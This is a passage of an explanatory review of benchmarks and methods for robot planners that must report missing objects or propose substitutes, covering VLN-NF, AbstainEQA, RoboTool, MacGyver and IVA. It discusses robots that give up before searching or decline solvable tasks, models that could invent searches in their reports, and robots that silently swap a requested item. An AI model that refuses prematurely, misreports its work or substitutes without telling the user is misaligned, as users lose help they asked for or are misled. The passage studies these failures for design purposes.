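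### VLN-NF

*VLN-NF*, published in April 2026, tests whether a simulated robot searches before it reports a target missing. Its commands are adapted from REVERIE, a set of instructions to go to a room in a scanned building and do something with an object there. GPT-3.5 replaced the object in each instruction with a plausible one that was not on the room's object list, and changed the verb to fit. For example, a command to turn off the exhaust fan in the laundry room became one to sit on the stool there.

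A detector then searched every panorama of the room for the new object. If the detector found it, the program excluded that object and tried another. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2%. The final set has 3,314 pairs, each made up of a feasible and an infeasible command that share a building, starting point and room. The object in the infeasible command is absent from the named room but may be elsewhere in the building.

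At each step, the robot can move to a neighbouring viewpoint, stop and identify the target, or choose NOT-FOUND. The main score, REV-SPL (Reach–Explore–Verify SPL), extends a common navigation measure, success weighted by path length. For each command it is:

R × D × C × min(x/L, L/x)

R is 1 if the robot reached the room and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the robot's final decision was correct and 0 otherwise. C is the share of the room's listed objects that came into view. L is the length of a reference search path, and x is the length of the robot's search. The published formula has two path terms, which multiply out to the one shown here. The benchmark averages the result over all commands.

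If the reference path is 10 metres long and the target is absent, some possible searches would score as follows:

| What the robot does in the room | Objects seen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports NOT-FOUND after 2 m | 50% | 10% |
| Reports NOT-FOUND after 10 m | 90% | 90% |
| Reports NOT-FOUND after 20 m | 100% | 50% |
| Wrongly reports the target found | Any | 0% |

The robot in the first row is right, but it gets little credit because it has little evidence. As written, the formula also gives a low score to a robot that sees the target from the doorway and correctly stops, if the reference path is long. REV-SPL therefore works better for judging reports of absence than ordinary searches, and testers should also publish the score's components.

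The researchers first added NOT-FOUND to DUET, an existing navigation model, and trained it to imitate the reference searches. It tended to report NOT-FOUND too early. Many paths through a room are reasonable, and the demonstrations contain no clear signal that a search is finished, so the model can learn to report NOT-FOUND without learning when that is justified.

In their own method, ROAM, a version of DUET trained only to reach rooms takes the robot to the right one. A language model then chooses where to look, using captions, detected objects and an estimate of how much open floor lies in each direction. The table gives results for 1,436 commands in buildings not used for training.

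| Method | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Room's objects seen | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
| DUET with NOT-FOUND | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 82.8% | 5.6% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 82.1% | 6.1% |

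ROAM's best REV-SPL is 45% higher than DUET's, but both are very low. GPT-4o made more correct decisions than GPT-3.5 but scored lower because its searches were more than twice as long.

Among the runs that reached the room, DUET decided correctly 63% of the time, and ROAM 64% with GPT-3.5 or 66% with GPT-4o. Most of ROAM's gain in correct decisions came from reaching the room more often. Half the commands are infeasible, so always choosing NOT-FOUND on arrival would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old, and a current model might judge the evidence better.

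When ROAM wrongly chose NOT-FOUND for a target that was present, it had failed to reach the room in 55.7% of cases. Another 31.0% came from errors in recognising the target and 13.3% from poor control of the search. The search prompt may contribute to the last group because it allows the model to answer "Not found" if it thinks it is moving in circles, even though that is a problem with the search and not evidence that the target is missing.

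### The same question in two homes

*Vision to Geometry* (Cai, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEER-Bench, which gives a simulated robot a series of tasks in the same home so that it can reuse what it saw earlier. The benchmark has 60 scenarios of five to ten tasks each, and 40% of the tasks are infeasible. Some of these are questions about a missing object, a missing room, or an object described with the wrong colour or location. Others send the robot to a target that matches no object in the home, such as one shown in a photograph of a different home.

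Some questions can be answered in one home but not in another. "Where did I set up my Christmas tree in the living room?" has an answer only in the home with a tree. In another example, the user asks about the lamp in the bedroom. One home has no bedroom but has lamps in the living room, so a robot that answered with one of those would be substituting a different lamp without telling the user.

Cai and colleagues' system, 3DSPMR, uses the share of each room's floor area that the camera has covered to decide when it has searched enough:

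coverage = floor area seen / total floor area

If the language model reaches a conclusion before the robot has sufficiently covered the relevant rooms, the software rejects it and continues the search. The software declares a task infeasible only when no area that might matter remains unexplored. With this check, the robot succeeded on 68.0% of navigation tasks, compared with 56.3% without it, and completed 25.0% of five-task series without a mistake, compared with 8.3%.

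These scores combine feasible and infeasible tasks, so they do not show how many reports of absence were false. The benchmark also classes a task as infeasible if the robot exceeds its step limit, so a robot that ran out of time could apparently get credit. Floor coverage does not measure whether the robot looked inside closed cupboards, so a robot can cover a whole kitchen without seeing any of the mugs in it.

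AbstainEQA, the benchmark in *When Robots Should Say “I Don’t Know”*, shows why it helps to ask the same question in two homes. It pairs 1,636 questions that a robot should decline with 1,636 that it can answer. Some in the first group assume something false, for example by asking about a teddy bear on a bed when there isn't one there. People declined 94.2% of these false-premise questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 39.7%, GPT-5 13.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.9%.

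Training raised a small vision-language model's accuracy in deciding whether to abstain from 59.6% to 86.5% across all question types, but the model had learned which phrasings usually call for abstention rather than what was in the scene. A version trained without images did equally well, and a simple classifier that only counted words reached 85.9%. In *VLN-NF*, people wrote the feasible commands and GPT-3.5 rewrote the infeasible ones, so a model could also learn to tell them apart by their wording. Anyone who trains on these commands should run the same test without images.

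The AbstainEQA questions also disrupted searches. An exploring agent reached the right place in 77.2% of runs with ordinary questions and 61.4% of runs with questions it should have declined to answer, and it processed 43% more camera frames with the latter. Among 100 successful runs, the path became shorter in 40 and longer in 44. Some of these questions were vague or depended on taste, so missing objects don't explain all of the change, but the agent evidently could not reliably tell when it had seen enough.

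### Prompts that decline at first sight

The written policy that Yeke and colleagues tested lets a planner decline when the requested object is not visible. That is right for a fixed arm that can see everything within reach. But a robot that can move and open cupboards would give up after one look if it followed this policy. In the example with p = 0.8 and d = 0.7, 55% of its reports that an object is missing would be wrong.

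RoboAbstention counts "search and act" plans as failures, so it rewards planners for reporting that an object is missing without searching for it first. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover longer interactions or changes in the scene. A builder who tuned a mobile robot's prompt on this benchmark could get a high score but end up with a robot that rarely searches for objects.

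Some "search and act" plans should count as failures because they assume that the search will succeed. The builder can write a prompt that rules out this assumption but still allows the search: "If the object is not in view, search the places you can reach, within the search limit. Do not plan to pick it up until you have seen it. If you do not find it, report where you looked." The builder has to test this prompt in rooms the robot can explore, because a photograph cannot show whether the robot searches well.

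### What the robot should report

A report that an object is missing should make clear how far the search went. For a red mug, it could look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | "I didn't find the red mug in the kitchen." |
| Where the robot looked | "I checked the counter, the table and the sink." |
| What it did not check | "I couldn't open the left cupboard, and I haven't been in the living room." |
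| Question | "Do you know where it might be, or should I try the living room?" |

Naming the room the robot searched lets the user notice if it was the wrong one. Searching the wrong room was the most common cause of ROAM's false reports. Listing the places the robot hasn't checked is often more useful than listing those it has, because the user may know that the red mug is in one of them, such as the left cupboard. Reporting "There is no red mug" would discourage the user from looking there.

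The software should compile both lists from the robot's log of completed movements and camera views, because a language model writing them unaided could invent a search, just as it can invent an object such as a dishwasher. The log should omit views the robot planned but never reached, and record closed containers separately from open surfaces. If part of the search used stored images, the report should give their age: "I last saw the living room this morning, and the mug wasn't on the table then."

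## Offering a substitute instead of making one silently

A user who asks a robot to put a dirty mug in the dishwasher probably wants the mug clean. If there is no dishwasher, a robot that only reports this may leave the mug dirty when it could have cleaned it another way. People often improvise when the usual tool is missing. *ToolDex* (Elmoghany, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dividing a cake with a spoon or chopsticks when there is no knife.

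But a robot that makes substitutions freely will also bring water to someone who needed cola. The builder has to decide which substitutes the robot may propose and which, if any, it may use without waiting for an answer.

### Finding an object that can do the job

Roboticists worked on substituting objects well before language models wrote plans. According to the survey *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022), their systems often compared the physical attributes of the available objects with those of the missing one. Some compared only shape, some compared both shape and material, and others used stored knowledge about what objects look like and what they are used for.

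*Tool Substitution with Shape and Material Reasoning Using Dual Neural Networks* (2019) explains why a robot choosing a substitute tool should consider material as well as shape. A mug can replace a missing scoop because it can hold beans, but a robot that needs a hammer should prefer a metal cup to a plastic one of the same shape. The system ranks candidates on both properties, and the researchers tested it with 30 real objects and six actions.

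*From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019) compared a robot's choices of substitute tools with those of human experts. Each of 11 queries named a missing tool and offered five randomly selected objects. The robot and the experts chose similar substitutes every time. However, the five objects may not have included a suitable substitute, so this agreement does not show that the chosen objects would have worked.

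A single similarity score also doesn't show why two objects match. *What Stands-in for a Missing Tool?* (2018) argues that the robot needs to know which aspects the objects share, and whether it can hold and move the substitute in the same way. A washing machine resembles a dishwasher in many ways, but its turning drum would break the mug. A sink is a better substitute because people wash mugs in it, even though it looks nothing like a dishwasher.

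A robot could experiment to find the features that matter. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with a grid world in which an agent frees a ball from a lava tile by pushing a box onto the tile. In a new grid without boxes, the agent could try every object, but that could be slow and dangerous. It does better if it has learned which features of the box mattered. In a game, the agent can learn this by changing an object's features one at a time and seeing what happens. That is much harder in a real home, where experiments can break things.

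### What language models propose

A language model has general knowledge about objects, so it can suggest substitutes that no engineer listed. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang et al., 2023) describes RoboTool, a planner built from four GPT-4 modules. The Analyzer identifies the fact that determines whether the task is feasible, the Planner chooses objects and steps, the Calculator works out positions, and the Coder writes the program.

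Xu and colleagues tested RoboTool on six tasks that the robots could not complete without a tool. A robot arm used a hammer as a hook to pull in a milk carton that was out of reach. A four-legged robot crossed the gap between two sofas by pushing a surfboard over it. RoboTool succeeded in 87% of simulated runs and 77% of real ones, with ten runs per task in each setting.

In the sofa task, the Analyzer calculated that the gap was 0.4 metres wide and compared this with the 0.1 metres the robot could cross. Without the Analyzer, average success in simulation fell to 42%, and the planner tended to use tools even when the gap was small enough to walk across. A builder who wants a robot to improvise should therefore have it first check whether the ordinary method works.

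In all these tasks, the robot achieves the requested result by a different method. A user who asks for the milk gets the milk, so the command was feasible. Bringing water instead of cola changes the result, and RoboTool's success rates don't show whether a planner can judge when that is acceptable. The robot may need permission even to change the method, since the surfboard's owner might not want a robot walking on it.

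Planners also need to recognise when nothing available will do. Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *MacGyver*, collected 1,683 written problems in which someone has to reach a goal with a short list of objects. People judged 377 of them unsolvable. On the 1,306 solvable problems, GPT-4 gave an infeasible solution 37.5% of the time and an efficient one only 18.9% of the time. Tian and colleagues examined 200 of the infeasible solutions and found these common errors:

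| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool in a way that cannot work | 42.4% | Stapling duct tape onto broken glasses |
| Missing the goal | 17.7% | Cutting up a comforter so that it takes less space in a suitcase |
| Using a tool that is not available | 16.9% | – |
| Misjudging space | 10.8% | Putting a shoe box inside a DVD case |
| Ignoring a stated constraint | 9.5% | – |

The comforter is the most instructive case for a robot builder. A robot with scissors could carry out the plan, and the pieces may well fit in the suitcase, but cutting up the comforter would ruin it.

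GPT-4 also often proposed solutions to the unsolvable problems, while Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 model tended to give up on solvable ones. Asking GPT-4 to check each step and revise its answer reduced the share of infeasible solutions by 9.7 percentage points. Tian and colleagues tried this only on solvable problems, so the result doesn't show whether the check would lead a model to report that a problem is unsolvable.

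Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models about 14,000 tasks, each with a description of the objects in a room and their parts. On average, the models chose the intended object 51% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. The scoring may be too strict, because each task has one accepted answer and another object might also have worked.

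When a model chose the right part, Qian and colleagues had a second model rate its explanation. Among conditions, those about the object the tool acts on had the lowest average rating, 2.8 out of 5. One such condition is that a piece of glass can cut only something softer than glass. The washing machine fails a condition of this kind because a mug cannot survive tumbling.

In November 2026, Elmoghany and colleagues published 10,853 recordings of people using ordinary and improvised tools. They asked models to list every tool in the scene that could do a task. A model got credit if its list included the tool the person had used, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each got credit in 80% of cases. The score doesn't measure how many unsuitable tools a model also listed.

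Using the tool was harder than naming it. The best of four methods for transferring the recorded movements to a robot hand succeeded in 55.1% of attempts, averaged over six tasks. This method let the hand scoop nuts successfully in 66.8% of attempts with a ladle but only 31.3% with a scooper. A planner that proposes a substitute therefore needs to account for how well the robot can handle it, and the robot may handle another object better than the one made for the job.

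### When a substitute is acceptable

Better suggestions would not settle whether the robot should act on them. A toy apple handed over as a real one and a shower turned on in place of a washing machine are poor substitutes, but a sensible one can also go wrong if the user had a different purpose in mind. Before it uses a substitute, a planner should have an answer to each of these questions:

- Is the purpose of the command known?
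- Does the substitute serve that purpose?
- Can the robot or the user undo the action?
- Has the user been told?

The user probably wants the mug clean, but may just want the counter clear before guests arrive. If someone in the home is ill, the user may want the hot wash that a dishwasher gives. The table covers the case where the user wants a clean mug and the robot has the skills described at the start, which do not include washing up.

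| Substitute | Does it serve the purpose? | Can it be undone? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug in the sink | Only partly, because someone still has to wash it | Yes | Offer it and mention the washing up |
| Wash the mug by hand | Yes, but the robot lacks the skill | Yes | Don't offer it |
| Run the mug through the washing machine | No, it would probably break | No | Don't offer it |

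The purpose of a command is harder to guess when it names something to eat or drink. A person with low blood sugar may ask for cola because it contains sugar. Diet cola would be the closest match in the kitchen by name, taste and appearance, but it has no sugar. Orange juice would supply the sugar, but a planner that hasn't been given the reason for the request has no basis for choosing it.

Knowing the user's habits helps. In a test of *CarryOn*, which stores what users tell it, the robot packed items for activities such as running or commuting. It got all 16 subtasks right when it knew the user's habits, compared with 16 of 20 when it relied on common sense. Stored preferences also change. In a sandwich-making test, all 24 subtasks were right with a remembered preference, but only 20 of 24 were right after the user revised it. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a planner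 should use a remembered preference to choose which substitute to offer, and still get the user's consent before using it.

The planner prompt in *CarryOn* forbids substituting another object for the target because "wrong-object execution cannot be undone downstream", whereas a failed search ends quickly and someone can correct it. If no skill does what the planner intends, the planner must return an empty plan and name what is missing. The prompt also requires the reply to the user and the planned action to describe the same act, which would rule out telling the user that the robot is fetching cola while sending the arm to the water.

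The same prompt is less strict when a stored rule lists things to avoid, and tells the planner to prefer a permitted alternative that still achieves the goal over a refusal. This makes sense for an open request such as "serve me food", where the user has not named an object. In one demonstration, a vegetarian user made that request, and the robot lifted a lid expecting a carrot but found meat. It corrected its record of the scene and declined to serve anything. A builder who copies both rules should state which one applies when the user names an object, because a model could otherwise read the second rule as permission to replace that object.

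Telling the user about a substitution matters most when they cannot easily check the result. *RoboFind* searches for the belongings of people who are blind or have low vision, and many of them cannot see whether the robot has reached the right object. If it wrongly reports that it has found the object, they could go to the wrong item or believe the search is over. The researchers suggest that future versions could describe the object so that the user can judge whether it is the right one, and ask for confirmation when the match is uncertain. The description would also help anyone who is in a different room from the robot.

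A robot that asks about every small change would be tiresome, so a builder may want to let it make some substitutions and report them afterwards. The decision depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with an extra question, as with the penalties in Derner's *CATWAY*.

If finding a mug unexpectedly in the sink is twice as much trouble for the user as answering a question, the robot should ask unless it is more than 50% sure that the user would agree. If a broken mug is 100 times as much trouble as a question, it should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. Few planners can judge a user's wishes that accurately, so it is safer for the robot to ask before any substitution that the user cannot easily reverse or that replaces an object the user named, unless the user has already given permission, for example by saying that any soda will do. Reporting the change afterwards is almost no trouble,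 so the robot should do so even when it had permission.

### How people react to the wrong item

Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, studied a robot that brings the wrong drink. Their 317 participants watched a short video of one of two robots and then read an illustrated story online. In the story, Chris, who has a knee injury, asks the robot for a can of Coke. In most versions, the robot brings Sprite instead, and Chris points out the mistake.

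The robot then either replies only "OK", apologises, gives Chris the drink for free, or offers either to go back and look again or to learn from a picture of a Coke can. Participants rated on five-point scales how satisfied Chris would be, how willing Chris would be to use the service again, and how polite the robot was. The figures for the correct drink come from a separate analysis.

| What the robot did | Satisfaction | Willingness to use it again | Politeness |
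|---|---|---|---|
| Brought the correct drink | 4.64 | 4.61 | 3.81 |
| Brought the wrong drink, replied "OK" | 2.16 | 2.66 | 3.24 |
| Brought the wrong drink, apologised | 2.46 | 3.06 | 3.97 |
| Brought the wrong drink, made it free | 2.68 | 2.99 | 3.62 |
| Brought the wrong drink, offered options | 2.36 | 3.12 | 3.69 |

Bringing the wrong drink cut satisfaction by more than half, and none of the robot's responses recovered much of the loss. Only the free drink clearly raised satisfaction, while the apology and the options clearly raised willingness to use the robot again. People who valued a good relationship with whoever serves them responded best to the apology, and those who cared more about efficiency responded best to the free drink. Politeness ratings are a poor guide for robot builders, because a robot that brought the wrong drink and apologized was rated about as polite as one that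 brought the right drink.

In half of the stories with a mistake, the robot had warned Chris that it might have trouble telling Coke from other sodas. The warning raised ratings of the robot's competence from 3.03 to 3.27 and trust in it from 2.73 to 3.01. Satisfaction rose only from 2.33 to 2.52, which could be due to chance. Managing expectations seems to help the robot's reputation more than it helps the user.

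The study doesn't quite test silent substitution, because there was a Coke on the counter. The command was feasible, and the robot misidentified the can. No version had the robot ask "There is no Coke. Would you like a Sprite?" before it fetched anything. Participants also judged how an imaginary customer would feel about an imaginary robot. Still, they judged the wrong item harshly even when the robot was courteous, which is a reason for the robot to ask before it sets off.

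Later work on service robots broadly supports the view that the response after a failure matters. Rosen Research Review's *When Robots Say Sorry* (2026) summarises a survey of people who had encountered robots in places such as hotels and airports. Customers responded best when a robot handled the recovery itself and offered a discount or voucher. A household robot can't offer either, so the nearest equivalent is to take the wrong item back and correct the mistake.

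A summary of studies from SMU, a university in Singapore, reports that an apology with an explanation helped humanoid robots restore customers' satisfaction. But when the robot failed at a basic task, such as delivering an order to the right place, customers reacted similarly to humanoid and other robots. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the more humanlike of their two robots fared no better or worse after the mistake, so a humanlike appearance is unlikely to make up for bringing the wrong drink.

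A more useful study would remove the requested item and compare a robot that silently brings another, one that announces the change as it acts, one that offers the substitute before acting, and one that only reports the problem. It could borrow from the design of *RFM-HRI* (2026), in which a robot on a hospital crash cart uses speech and visual cues to guide people to medical supplies. Participants then report their emotional reactions and how they would prefer the robot to recover. People who have met a real robot should give more reliable answers than people who have only read about Chris.

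### Training a robot to propose an alternative

Hsieh and colleagues trained a VLA to check a command before moving. Their method, Instruct-Verify-Act (IVA), builds on an earlier VLA called LLARVA. If a user asks the robot to close a safe and the scene contains only a jar, IVA should reply that it doesn't see a safe and ask whether the user means the jar. If the request is absurd, such as opening an elephant, IVA should say that it can't find an elephant and stop.

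The training data came from RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 800 episodes per task. About 65% of the episodes included commands naming a plausible but absent object, introduced at 10% of the steps, and about 20% included commands naming an absurd one. A language model made these commands by replacing the object in a valid command. In one training example, the user asks the robot to take the drawer off the grill, and the robot offers a substitute by asking whether they mean the chicken. The robot moves only after the user replies "Yes" and gives the corrected command.

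Hsieh and colleagues tested IVA on nine tasks, with 25 episodes each. It detected every request for a plausible but absent object. The table gives IVA's results for absurd requests and valid commands, and LLARVA's success on valid commands. The overall score is the average of IVA's success on valid commands and its detection rate across both kinds of false request.

| Task | Absurd requests detected | Valid commands, IVA | Valid commands, LLARVA | IVA overall |
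|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take meat off grill | 100% | 16% | 4% | 58% |
| Open drawer | 80% | 32% | 40% | 61% |
| Push buttons | 100% | 36% | 32% | 68% |
| Put money in safe | 100% | 28% | 40% | 64% |
| Reach and drag | 100% | 60% | 44% | 80% |
| Slide block | 100% | 92% | 88% | 96% |
| Sweep to dustpan | 100% | 88% | 60% | 94% |
| Turn tap | 80% | 32% | 40% | 61% |
| Close jar | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

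IVA detected an average of 95.6% of absurd requests across the tasks. The paper's text gives 97.78%, which matches the average for plausible and absurd requests combined. On valid commands, IVA succeeded 42.7% of the time and LLARVA 38.7%. The margins of error are about eight points either way, so IVA may be slightly better, equal or somewhat worse on these commands.

The comparison with LLARVA is less impressive than it looks. LLARVA detected none of the false requests because its developers trained it only on valid commands, so it never learned to decline. IVA's overall score is about 51 points higher on average, and about 49 of those points come from detection. A fairer comparison would put a vision-language model in front of LLARVA, prompted so that it can decline, and let LLARVA move only when that model accepts the command.

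The "close jar" task also shows a weakness in the overall score. IVA scores 50% on this task without ever closing the jar, because it declines or corrects every false request. The results don't separate false refusals from failed movements, so a 0% on valid commands could mean that the arm missed the lid or that the robot asked an unnecessary question.

IVA's suggestions may depend more on the scene than on the command. The researchers made each false command by replacing the object in a valid one, so the right suggestion is always the original object. The paper's examples include "Do you mean jar?" as a reply to both a request about a safe and one about a tree. A model could produce both replies without working out what the user was trying to achieve, if it had learned that the task in scenes with a jar is to close the jar. Other VLAs similarly learn to complete a familiar task whatever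 the command.

Asking "Do you mean...?" suits a slip of the tongue, such as calling a jar a safe. But someone who asks the robot to put a mug in the dishwasher does not mean the washing machine, and a distracted user could answer "Yes" to "Do you mean the washing machine?" and end up with a broken mug. An offer should state what would change: "I can't find a dishwasher. I can put the mug in the sink, but I can't wash it. Shall I do that?"

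A builder who trains or tests a planner to make such offers should include cases where the user refuses, asks for something else or doesn't answer. In the published examples from IVA, the user always agrees. For each case, the tester should record whether the arm moved before the user answered, and whether the robot left the mug alone when the user refused.
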